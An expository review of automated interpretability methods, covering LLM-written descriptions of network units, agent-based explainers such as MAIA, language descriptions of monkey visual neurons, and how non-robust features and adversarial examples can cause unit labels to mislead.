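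A good description also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything. Chen cites findings by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers, or SAEs with random feature directions, score close to ordinary ones. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on the words it reads, so a direction that happens to activate on one word can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

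When Paulo and colleagues applied a completely untrained SAE to a trained model, its descriptions had a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. The scores can therefore apparently look more informative about the network when the baseline is an untrained SAE than when it is an untrained transformer.

### A stricter language for descriptions

Some errors in descriptions come from ordinary language. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contained the phrase "related to". One description read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. They suggested writing descriptions in a programming language or another formal system instead.

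*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changes the hypothesis space from any short English text to combinations of a few components. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Users can put components in sequence, join them with "or", make them optional, or restrict them to a context such as politics.

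Boggust and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o mini, to write descriptions in this structured language and in English for SAE directions in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The two kinds of description were about equally accurate overall, although statistical tests established this for only some of the measures. The structured descriptions were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two English methods.

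The clearest gain from structured descriptions was in consistency. When the explainer was given different samples of text that activated the same direction, it wrote an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two directions respond to the same thing. Structured descriptions also let researchers count components across a whole model. Later layers needed longer and more abstract descriptions. An explainer can repeat the same mistake, however, so consistent descriptions aren't necessarily accurate.

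The language can also help people understand a description. In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a structured or English description of a direction, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that shouldn't. For 9 of the 12 directions, they separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with the structured description as with the English one. One direction activated on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who read the structured description included "p.m.", while one person who read the English version wrote about the evening and left it out.

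Short descriptions can also lose detail. One direction activated strongly on days of the week within full sentences, but its structured description named only the days. Many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly. Another description, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggested that "guitarist" would strongly activate a direction that responded to the names of famous musicians. For units that respond to many unrelated things, the descriptions were often long lists joined by "or". The models also sometimes misread the new language.

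Boggust and colleagues built the language by examining thousands of SAE directions and adding components for patterns they recognized, until it could describe every one. They would not have added a component for a pattern they didn't recognize. The language still relies on ordinary words to name its fields and contexts. For example, it has no component for comparing the sounds of two words. To describe the invented unit's response to rhymes, the explainer would have to write "rhymes" as the name of a field or context and leave the reader to decide what counts as a rhyme.

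## Explainers that choose their own test inputs

An explainer that only reads excerpts can't test its description on cases the excerpts lack, such as "bus stop" for the unit that activates on "don't stop". One remedy is to let the explainer write "bus stop" itself, run the phrase through the network and check the activation. Since 2023, researchers have built explainers that do this repeatedly. A language model proposes a description, makes some inputs that should activate the unit if the description is right and others that shouldn't, records the activations and revises the description.

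The loop resembles closed-loop synthesis, but these explainers mostly change the inputs by writing words. XDream instead altered the numeric code used to generate an image, so it could also make changes that have no name.

### Functions with known answers

It is hard to grade an explainer on real units because nobody knows the right descriptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses more than 2,000 artificial functions with known rules. Most transform numbers or strings of letters. Others take words and use a language model to compute the output. One of these returns a value near 1 for words related to road transport and near 0 for other words. The explainer chooses inputs, receives the outputs, and writes a description of the function.

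The best explainer, GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its results on functions that respond to a concept show one reason. A description passed if another model could use it to pick the right word out of three. When GPT-4 chose all the test words itself, it succeeded 56% of the time. When it received ten words, two of them related to the concept, and ran no experiments, it succeeded 89% of the time. Its success rate was also 89% when it could experiment after seeing those ten words.

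GPT-4 tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", although it was told to try obscure and abstract words too. A function that responds to arachnids barely responds to any of these, so the results give no clue about what to try next. Testing its own inputs helped GPT-4 more with functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. On these, it succeeded 74% of the time with examples alone, 78% with its own inputs alone, and 92% with both.

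Explainers also missed local exceptions. Some functions follow a simple rule except in one small region. For example, one function returns a country's capital but gives "undefined" for countries in South America. Some of the numeric functions break their rule only within an interval 5 to 20 units wide, while the explainer can test values from −128 to 128. If it tests every twentieth number, it has only a 25% chance of hitting an interval 5 units wide.

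### Experiments on image networks

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the same idea to units in image networks. Their system, MAIA, uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images. It writes short programs that call a set of tools, reads the results, and decides what to test next. The tools can:

- find the 15 photographs in a large dataset that activate the unit most;
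- generate new images from a text prompt;
- edit an image according to an instruction, such as replacing a dog with a cat;
- describe or summarize images, using a fresh copy of the model that doesn't know the current hypothesis.

MAIA can test whether a unit that responds to a bow tie on a pet also responds to one on a child. Removing either the photographs or the image generator made MAIA perform worse, and a stronger generator made it perform better.

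Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. They compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, an earlier system that describes a fixed set of the images that activate a unit most. For a quarter of the units, they also compared them with descriptions by human experts who used MAIA's tools. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven neutral ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the prompts that fitted each description best and worst, and the researchers measured how strongly the resulting images activated the units.

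MAIA generally did better than MILAN and often about as well as the experts, but the results varied greatly by layer. In the last block of layers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, images that fitted MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for neutral images. In the first block, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69, so the descriptions barely predicted activation. The experts' descriptions did no better there, since neutral images activated the units slightly more than matching images did. But in the single layer before that block, the averages differed clearly, at 7.28 and 3.53, so descriptions do not steadily become less predictive closer to the input. Each of these early results covers only 10 or 15 units.

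The team also built 85 artificial units from a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to an expert's 53% of the time. This shows that MAIA can often find a verbal description of a unit when one exists. The test provides little evidence about units that no phrase describes, because every artificial unit was built from a phrase.

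MAIA's descriptions can also help improve a classifier. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained one on pictures in which each dog breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. Its accuracy was 73.1% on pictures with different pairings. MAIA examined 50 of its units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier using only those units reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for one using 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method using the same unbalanced data.

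### Seeking confirming cases

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human supervision, partly because it tends to look for evidence that confirms its hypothesis and draws conclusions from small samples. These habits could produce an incomplete description of the invented unit from the previous section, which responds strongly to legal text and more weakly to rhymes. An explainer testing the hypothesis "legal text" might write 12 contract passages and 12 controls about cooking, sport and travel. Every contract passage would activate the unit and no control would, so the explainer would accept the description and miss the unit's response to rhymes.

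Random controls would help only a little, because few texts rhyme. Controls written by the explainer may help even less, because nothing would lead it to write verse. A more informative test would start with texts that activate the unit but do not fit the description, though finding them requires searching a dataset.

The image tools also introduce errors. MAIA's editor often failed to remove things from images, so the researchers instructed MAIA to request replacements instead. An image that doesn't match its prompt can make a correct description look wrong.

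*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools so that the agent can run several pieces of code per experiment and reuse earlier results. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label SAE directions. The agent's instructions are to try one to three prompts or edits at a time and to conclude after 25 rounds. Such small experiments need less computation but make the small-sample problem harder to avoid.

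### Discarding descriptions or revising them

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure that tests descriptions of units in image classifiers but doesn't revise them. It selects units whose strongest activations are far above their typical ones, then groups the images that most activate each unit by similarity. It gives each group the two best-matching concepts from a fixed list. An image generator then produces new pictures for each concept, and the procedure calculates the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images do.

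The top images alone suggested two concepts for one unit, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The test distinguished between them, with an activation rate of 98% for the first and 26% for the second.

The average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an established method that doesn't verify its labels. But Ji and colleagues discard every concept with a below-average rate and then recompute the average, which raises the figure without improving any description. In the example above, dropping "small round beards" raises the unit's average from 62% to 98%. Without this step, the method reached 73%, a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, though leaving out units with no clear preference may have raised it too.

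The test also depends on the generator. For a network trained on satellite images, the average fell to 75%, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views. A low activation rate can therefore mean that the concept is wrong or that the generator rendered it poorly.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the full loop of proposing, testing and revising to language models. The system writes 12 texts that should activate a unit and 12 matched controls, then scores each description on seven measures, including whether a model can use the description to identify activating texts and how far apart the two groups' activations are. It then revises the description based on the measures on which it did worst, and repeats the process.

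The first description of one SAE direction was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, every leading description mentioned informal French, which the first had missed. For another direction, descriptions as different as "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored about equally well. The system reported that this direction was probably polysemantic and did not choose one description. Both results improve on a pipeline that always returns a single sentence.

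The overall gain is much less certain. A revised description ranked first for 64% of units with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance, and GPT-4o mini's original descriptions ranked first more often than chance would predict. Comparing only the final description with the original, on new texts, would be a better test.

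Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the loop doesn't always improve a description, and that language models are worse at writing informative tests for features that are abstract or depend on context.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

The strongest evidence that short descriptions can capture what drives a unit comes from the monkey visual cortex. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They wrote and tested a description of each neuron in six steps:

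1. The digital twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers keep the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons that fire enough at rest for an image to suppress them, they also keep the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that can process images, writes a detailed caption for each photograph, covering its colours, textures, shapes and layout.
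3. Gemini reads the 15 captions from one extreme and writes a paragraph about what they share. It describes the visible pattern, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, and avoids naming an object such as an eye. It also says what can vary.
4. Gemini turns the paragraph into 15 varied prompts, and Imagen 4.0, an image generator, draws one picture from each.
5. A program rotates each picture through a full circle, shifts it slightly, and changes its size by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response.
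6. The researchers compare that response with the predicted responses to all 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini never revises the paragraph after seeing the results. Using captions helps because such models are known to be better at comparing many texts than many images. The researchers checked the captions by having Imagen redraw photographs from them. The redrawn pictures were much more similar to the originals than to random photographs.

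For comparison, the researchers rotated, shifted and resized random photographs in the same way. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each kind of image reached the most extreme 5% or 1% of predicted responses, with the result for random photographs in brackets.

| Area and type of description | Neurons | Extreme 5% | Extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites the neuron | 205 | 96.1% (8.8%) | 84.4% (0.0%) |
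| V1, what excites the neuron | 438 | 96.1% (8.1%) | 80.6% (0.7%) |
| V4, what suppresses the neuron | 166 | 97.6% (13.3%) | 78.9% (0.0%) |
| V1, what suppresses the neuron | 343 | 56.6% (23.5%) | 47.8% (4.0%) |

The descriptions are also sensible, though they revealed no new kinds of tuning. In V1 they mention edges at particular angles, fine or coarse patterns, and contrast, while in V4 they combine shape, colour and texture. Lad and colleagues point out that the procedure recovered the known properties of V1 even though its instructions contained no neuroscience. But the instructions did ask Gemini to describe orientation and contrast, so it wasn't entirely free to choose what to mention.

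Lad and colleagues also tested whether neurons with similar responses received similar descriptions. Across all pairs of neurons, response similarity and description similarity had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, and shuffling the neurons brought the correlation close to zero. The descriptions therefore retain some of what distinguishes one neuron from another, but lose much of it.

### What the monkey results support

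The results show that a paragraph often contains enough information to produce an image with an extreme predicted response, which is much easier than predicting a neuron's responses in general. The top 5% of ImageNet contains 60,000 photographs, while each description comes from only 15. In mouse V1, the digital twin predicted responses above half the maximum for only 1.6% of natural patches. If monkey neurons are similar, an image could reach the top 5% and still fall below half the maximum. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the new images with the 15 original photographs.

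The test also can't reveal an omission like the missing rhymes. If a V4 neuron responded most to eye-like shapes and slightly less to grids, a description that mentioned only the eye-like shapes would pass easily. A simulation score over a wide range of images would be more likely to reveal the omission.

In the comparison with random photographs, it isn't clear how many images each percentage depends on. The paper says it counts a neuron's best generated image, but it also shows medians. The best of 15 random photographs for each neuron would reach the top 5% about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. The 8–9% for random photographs must therefore come from a different count, and the comparison is fair only if the generated images were counted in the same way. The top 1% is less sensitive to this problem, since the best of 15 unrotated photographs would reach it about 14%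 of the time, far below 80.6% or 84.4%.

Random photographs also differ from Imagen's pictures in style. A better comparison would use pictures generated from other neurons' descriptions. If those worked nearly as well, the success would come mostly from features that excite many neurons. The correlations between neurons suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

**Position, size and rotation.** The descriptions often left out a feature's position, size or angle. The program in step 5 searched for these separately, and all the percentages in the table include that search. This matters particularly in V1, where a classic tuning curve measures how responses vary with the angle of an edge. A description such as "a sharp dark edge" could succeed because the program found the right angle. The results for random photographs show that the search alone isn't enough, but they don't show whether the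 descriptions would have been enough without it. Lad and colleagues report that the search helped less in V1 than in V4, so the missing angles may have mattered less than expected.

The researchers tested the new images on digital twins, which are models of the recorded neurons, rather than on a monkey. They kept only neurons whose twins predicted real responses with a correlation above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded V1 neurons and 52% of those in V4. The 96.1% success rate in V4 therefore amounts to about half of the recorded V4 neurons. The excluded neurons may be harder to describe, or their recordings may have been noisier. Similar twins predicted responses in living animals fairly well in the earlier V4 experiments, so the results are probably not just an artefact of the model. However, the size of the effect in real neurons is uncertain.

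The photographs come from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy for Gemini to describe, for Imagen to draw and for the twin to detect. Lad and colleagues answer that shared data alone can't explain the success, because random ImageNet photographs pass through the same twin and rarely reach the extremes. They accept that this doesn't show whether the descriptions would hold for images unlike ImageNet's, such as scientific images or artistic drawings.

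The V4 twin also uses a network with adversarial training, meaning that its developers trained it on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. This discourages the network from relying on patterns that such changes can disrupt, which are often invisible to people. The researchers then fitted only a weighted sum of the network's features to each neuron. If a V4 neuron responded to a pattern that those features don't capture, the twin would probably fail to reproduce that response, even before Gemini wrote anything. The high success rate in V4 is therefore weak evidence that the real neurons have no such sensitivity.

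### Why suppression was harder to describe in V1

Descriptions of what suppresses a V1 neuron mostly either worked well or failed completely. They succeeded for 47.8% of neurons when the threshold was the lowest 1% of responses, and for only 59.5% when it was relaxed to the lowest 10%.

Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images may suppress the same V1 neuron, because an image can differ from the preferred one in angle, spacing, position and so on. A single paragraph would then combine unrelated cases. They also suggest that precise angles and spacings may be hard to convey in words, for any of three reasons:

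- People rarely specify such details in the text that models learn from.
- Current models may fail to represent or draw these details even when a prompt includes them.
- Ordinary language may be too coarse for them.

The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but difficulty with fine detail doesn't easily explain why only the descriptions of suppression did poorly. Lad and colleagues note that a badly drawn image should miss the narrow range that excites a neuron more easily than the broad range that suppresses it. Descriptions of what excites V1 neurons should therefore have done worse, but they succeeded 96.1% of the time. The results fit better with the idea that one paragraph combines many kinds of suppression, which researchers could test by writing a separate description for each group of similar suppressive images.

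### What a sentence can change

An explainer that generates its test images from sentences can vary only what the sentences specify and the generator can draw. Suppose one unit responds to the shape of a cat's ears, and another to a faint pixel pattern that accompanies cats in photographs. If the generator reproduces the pattern, a prompt for a cat activates both units and replacing the cat with a dog lowers both activations, so "cats" passes the test for both. If it doesn't, the second unit stays inactive and the explainer rejects "cats" for that unit, but other prompts are unlikely to lead it to the pattern.

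More rounds of revision don't solve this, because every round uses the same kind of input. A better image generator might not help either, since developers judge generators largely by what people can see. XDream could evolve an image of "something black with orange below" without a description, but MAIA would have to generate that phrase first.

Agents that write code could partly avoid the limit. MAIA's function for measuring a unit's activation accepts any image, so in principle MAIA could draw a grating or change individual pixels. But its image tools work from written prompts, and the instructions in *AnyBottle* tell the agent to use only the tools it has. An agent would also need a reason to try a particular pixel pattern, and captions or top-activating photographs are unlikely to provide one if the pattern is too faint to see.

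## Non-robust features and why descriptions mislabel them

The unit that responds to a faint pixel pattern in cat images was hypothetical, but image classifiers do seem to rely on such patterns. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a network.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker might start with a photograph of a dog that the network classifies correctly. The attacker uses gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the score for "cat", while keeping the total change below a limit, usually written ε. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network classifies it as a cat, often with high confidence. The same change often makes other networks misclassify the image too, even ones with a different architecture.

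Many early explanations treated adversarial examples as a malfunction caused, for instance, by overfitting or by the huge number of dimensions in an image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the changes made to the image work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

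Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0,

which means that f tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is robustly useful if

E[min over allowed changes d of y f(x + d)] > 0,

so that it still goes with the correct label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

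Such a feature can predict the label almost perfectly. Suppose that grey images of 10,000 pixels show either dogs (y = +1) or cats (y = −1). A fixed pattern p assigns +1 to half the pixels and −1 to the other half. In dog images, each pixel is brighter by 0.005 where p is +1 and darker by 0.005 where p is −1, on a scale from 0 to 1. In cat images, the pattern is reversed. Everything else in the picture makes each pixel vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, so no single pixel gives the pattern away. But consider the average

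f(x) = (1/10,000) Σ pᵢxᵢ.

If the other variation is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging reduces its standard deviation to 0.002. The value of f is then about 0.005 for dogs and −0.005 for cats, and its sign gives the right class 99.4% of the time. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 can subtract 0.01 × p from a dog image, which takes f from 0.005 to −0.005. Real pixels vary together, so a real case would be messier, but the example shows how a pattern can be highly predictive, invisible and easy to reverse. (Rescaling f to a variance of one would not affect any of this.)

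### Two experiments on training data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started with an adversarially trained network, because adversarial training discourages reliance on such features. For each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network doesn't use should still come from the randomly picked image, so those features should no longer predict the label.

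They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they used the same procedure with an ordinary network to build a second set of images.

| Training method and data | Normal test images | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
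| Ordinary training, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Here ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes. With ε = 0.5, a change spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can alter each value by at most about 0.009.

The network in the third row had no adversarial training, yet it resisted attacks far better than the one in the first row. Some of the vulnerability therefore depends on what the training data contains. But the third-row network is still much less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one, so either the procedure leaves some non-robust features in the images or the vulnerability has another cause as well.

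The second experiment made non-robust features the main guide to the label. The researchers chose a target class for each training image, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign that class, and relabelled the image to match. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

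With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, each original class always had the same wrong target. A network could then learn the training labels from the visible content, but that rule would give wrong answers on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. This second result is more striking because the network learned the invisible patterns even though it could have learned a visible rule.

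The same two versions gave 87.9% and 64.4% on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. These figures are harder to compare with guessing because dogs make up 118 of the subset's 203 original categories.

### Are the features real?

The basic result seems solid. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the second experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The dispute is mostly about how to explain the result.

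In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments published in the online journal Distill in 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that adversarial changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh estimated that these could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version on the ImageNet subset, a substantial share that still leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. Leakage is also a less likely explanation for the harder version, where the visible features in each image strongly favour a wrong answer.

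In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it generalized to the original test set, as the network trained by Ilyas and colleagues had. Wallace therefore treats their experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. This makes their result less surprising, and it means good test accuracy alone can't show that the useful information is invisible. That claim also depends on how small their changes to the images were.

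In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier rather than any property of the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and note that a network can't learn to classify well from them.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then measured how much attacks on the original network changed the other four's outputs. A score of 1 means the attack changed the outputs about as much as replacing the image with one from the target class. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, so they probably exploited quirks of the original network. At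 8/255, only 0.2% scored that low. Larger attacks therefore mostly exploit something the networks share, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' view. But the networks could also share a bias that comes from their design rather than the data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and so are not widely useful. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary classification, matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then tested how well the learned representations supported classification, relative to the result from normal images. In the worst of the four cases, the robust version retained 0.791 of the normal performance and the non-robust version only 0.307.

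This is a good reason not to think of non-robust features as hidden meaning in images. It matters less for describing a unit in a classifier, because the unit can depend on a shortcut even if the shortcut is useful for nothing else.

Crawford and colleagues add that a dataset's contents may not divide neatly into "robust" and "non-robust" features. An ordinary network trained on their robust dataset classified only 2.0% of images correctly under an attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The successful attacks mostly transferred to similar networks, which suggests that non-robust features had come back. The features a network uses depend on both the images and how it processes them.

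### Superposition as an explanation

Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which features overlap because a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks with more superposition were also more vulnerable to attack, but drew only tentative conclusions about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition could be the main cause.

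If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, then measuring the activations along the direction of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The second term, interference, is usually small because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel. But an attacker can make the effects add up. If 400 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.0. The change looks like noise because the 400 features have nothing else in common.

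Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When the features were made rarer, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because nobody can count the true features in a real network.

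The two accounts can be combined. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used similar small networks but made 70 of the 100 features non-robust by giving them values of at most 0.2, against up to 6 for the others. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, which left fewer features to represent. By a rough calculation from those settings, the attacks could change an input by several times the largest value of a non-robust feature, so it isn't surprising that the networks dropped them. Features in real images may not separate so cleanly into robust and non-robust.

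A good description of a unit depends on which account applies. If the unit responds to a fragile pattern in the data, "dog" is the wrong label. If it responds to dogs but also picks up interference from hundreds of other features, "dog" correctly labels the feature but only partly describes the unit. In the second case, separating the overlapping directions better might solve much of the problem.

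### How a fragile pattern gets an ordinary name

Suppose a unit in a classifier responds only to the invented pattern p, with an activation of 2.2 + 400 f(x). Its activation is 4.2 for a typical dog photograph and 0.2 for a typical cat photograph. Subtracting 0.01 × p from the dog photograph lowers the activation to 0.2, but a person would write the same caption for both versions.

Because the two images share a caption, any prediction based on the caption alone must be the same for both. Their activations are 0.2 and 4.2, so the prediction is wrong by at least 2.0 for one of them. Predicting 2.2 achieves this minimum. A more skilled writer or a longer caption would help only if the caption differed between the two images. More generally, the lowest possible mean squared error is the average variance of the activation among images that share a caption.

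Under this bound, captions can't predict the unit on all images, but the explainer can still easily write a description. In natural photographs, the pattern correlates with dogs, so the images with the highest activations will all show dogs, and the explainer will write "dog". With equal numbers of typical dogs and cats, this description has a correlation of 0.93 with the unit's activation, which would be an excellent simulation score. Adding or subtracting the pattern so that it no longer depends on the animal would reduce the correlation to zero, and swapping the patterns between dogs and cats would reduce it to −0.93. An ordinary dataset doesn't include these altered images, so the wrong label gets a high score, even though giving no label would be more accurate.

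As with the hypothetical cat unit, a test with generated images would confirm the wrong label if the generator reproduced the pattern. In Li and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to remove noise, as diffusion models are, learned little of use from non-robust features. This weakly suggests that generators may reproduce such patterns poorly.

The bound also assumes that the captioner can't detect the pattern. That is reasonable for a person but less certain for a captioning model, since adversarial changes often transfer between networks. Such a model might caption the altered dog as a cat. The word "dog" would then predict the unit well, but only because the captioner had made the same mistake as the classifier, and a person reading the description would still misunderstand it.

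The weakest step in the argument is applying a result about whole networks to single units. Ilyas and colleagues showed that whole networks can classify from non-robust features, but not that any single unit tracks only those features. A real unit might respond partly to the shape of a dog's ears and partly to a fragile pattern, in which case the description "dog" would be partly right. If the pattern supplied half of the 4.0 difference in activation between dogs and cats, altering the photograph would lower the activation by 2.0, and the unavoidable error would be 1.0.

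### Tests on labelled units

No published experiment appears to test descriptions written by a language model against non-robust features in this way, so the claim that automated interpretability mislabels such units is an inference. Earlier studies come fairly close to such a test, but the labels they tested came from other sources.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 photographs. For every unit in three image classifiers, they compared the 1% of normal photographs that activated it most with the top 1% of adversarial ones. On normal photographs, one unit in VGG-16 looked like a bird-head detector. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to real birds. Dong and colleagues conclude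 that such units don't truly detect objects.

A shorter paper with the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), applied the labelling method of *Network Dissection*. In VGG-16, 34.6% of the tested units matched an object on normal images, but only 6.4% did on adversarial images. The figures for ResNet-18 were 33.8% and 6.1%. Adversarial training with an added penalty for unstable representations raised the share on adversarial images to 17.4% in VGG-16, but only to 6.8% in ResNet-18.

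*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes an invisible change to an image that made a scene classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in units labelled as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in units labelled as detectors of beds, people's heads and sofas, at places in the image where there were no such objects.

These results show that the labels fail on adversarial images, but the labels may still correctly describe what activates the units on normal photographs. To make a network answer "bird", an attack has to raise whatever the "bird" output depends on, which likely includes any genuine bird-head detector. The attack could activate that detector through a quirk in the earlier layers that never matters for real photographs. Dong's team attacked several networks at once to make the changes more general,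 but the networks they tested were among those they attacked.

A better test would make the changes with a separately trained network, so that quirks of the tested network affect the results less. An explainer would first describe units from normal photographs. Researchers would then measure each unit's activation on images of dogs and cats, both unaltered and altered towards the other class, and compare how much it depends on the visible animal and on the direction of the change. The visible animal would not affect the invented unit's activation. Real units would probably depend on both, and the sizes of the two effects would show how misleading a label like "dog" is.

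Non-robust features might also mislead a network on unmodified photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 such images. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features misled the ordinary network on the second group. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of that group correctly.

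That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had selected images that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy could only rise. Many of the images were also probably borderline cases that any small change might tip. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new ones joined it, as expected if borderline cases were moving in both directions. Still, photographs on which the two networks disagree are a sensible place to look for units whose labels fail without an attack.

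### Hard to describe, but not impossible

Every feature a network computes has some description, since the network's weights specify it exactly. A list of 10,000 signs and the instruction to multiply and average are enough to describe the invented pattern. A researcher could store this description in a small file, use it to predict the unit's activation almost perfectly, or amplify the pattern until people could see it. But the pattern has no short description in ordinary words that would let a reader predict the activation.

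A short phrase can still identify such a feature indirectly. "The faint pattern that accompanies dogs in this dataset" is accurate, and much better than "dog", because readers can tell from it that a picture of a dog may not be enough to activate the feature. But nobody could use the phrase to predict the feature's activation on a new image without also having the pattern.

A feature can be invisible to people and still be easy to describe. If p consisted of vertical stripes one pixel wide, "very faint, fine vertical stripes" would describe it well, even though a person looking at the photograph would see nothing. A language model with the right measuring tool could test that description. Real non-robust features seem harder to describe. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes them as noise-like and generally not recognizable to people.

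Non-robust features may also depend on the rest of the picture. Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from images that misled the ordinary network and combined it with the coarse structure of other photographs. The network gave the original wrong answer in 0.17% of cases, compared with 99.9% when they put the fine detail back into its own image. If so, a description would have to cover the fine detail, the rest of the picture and how the two line up.

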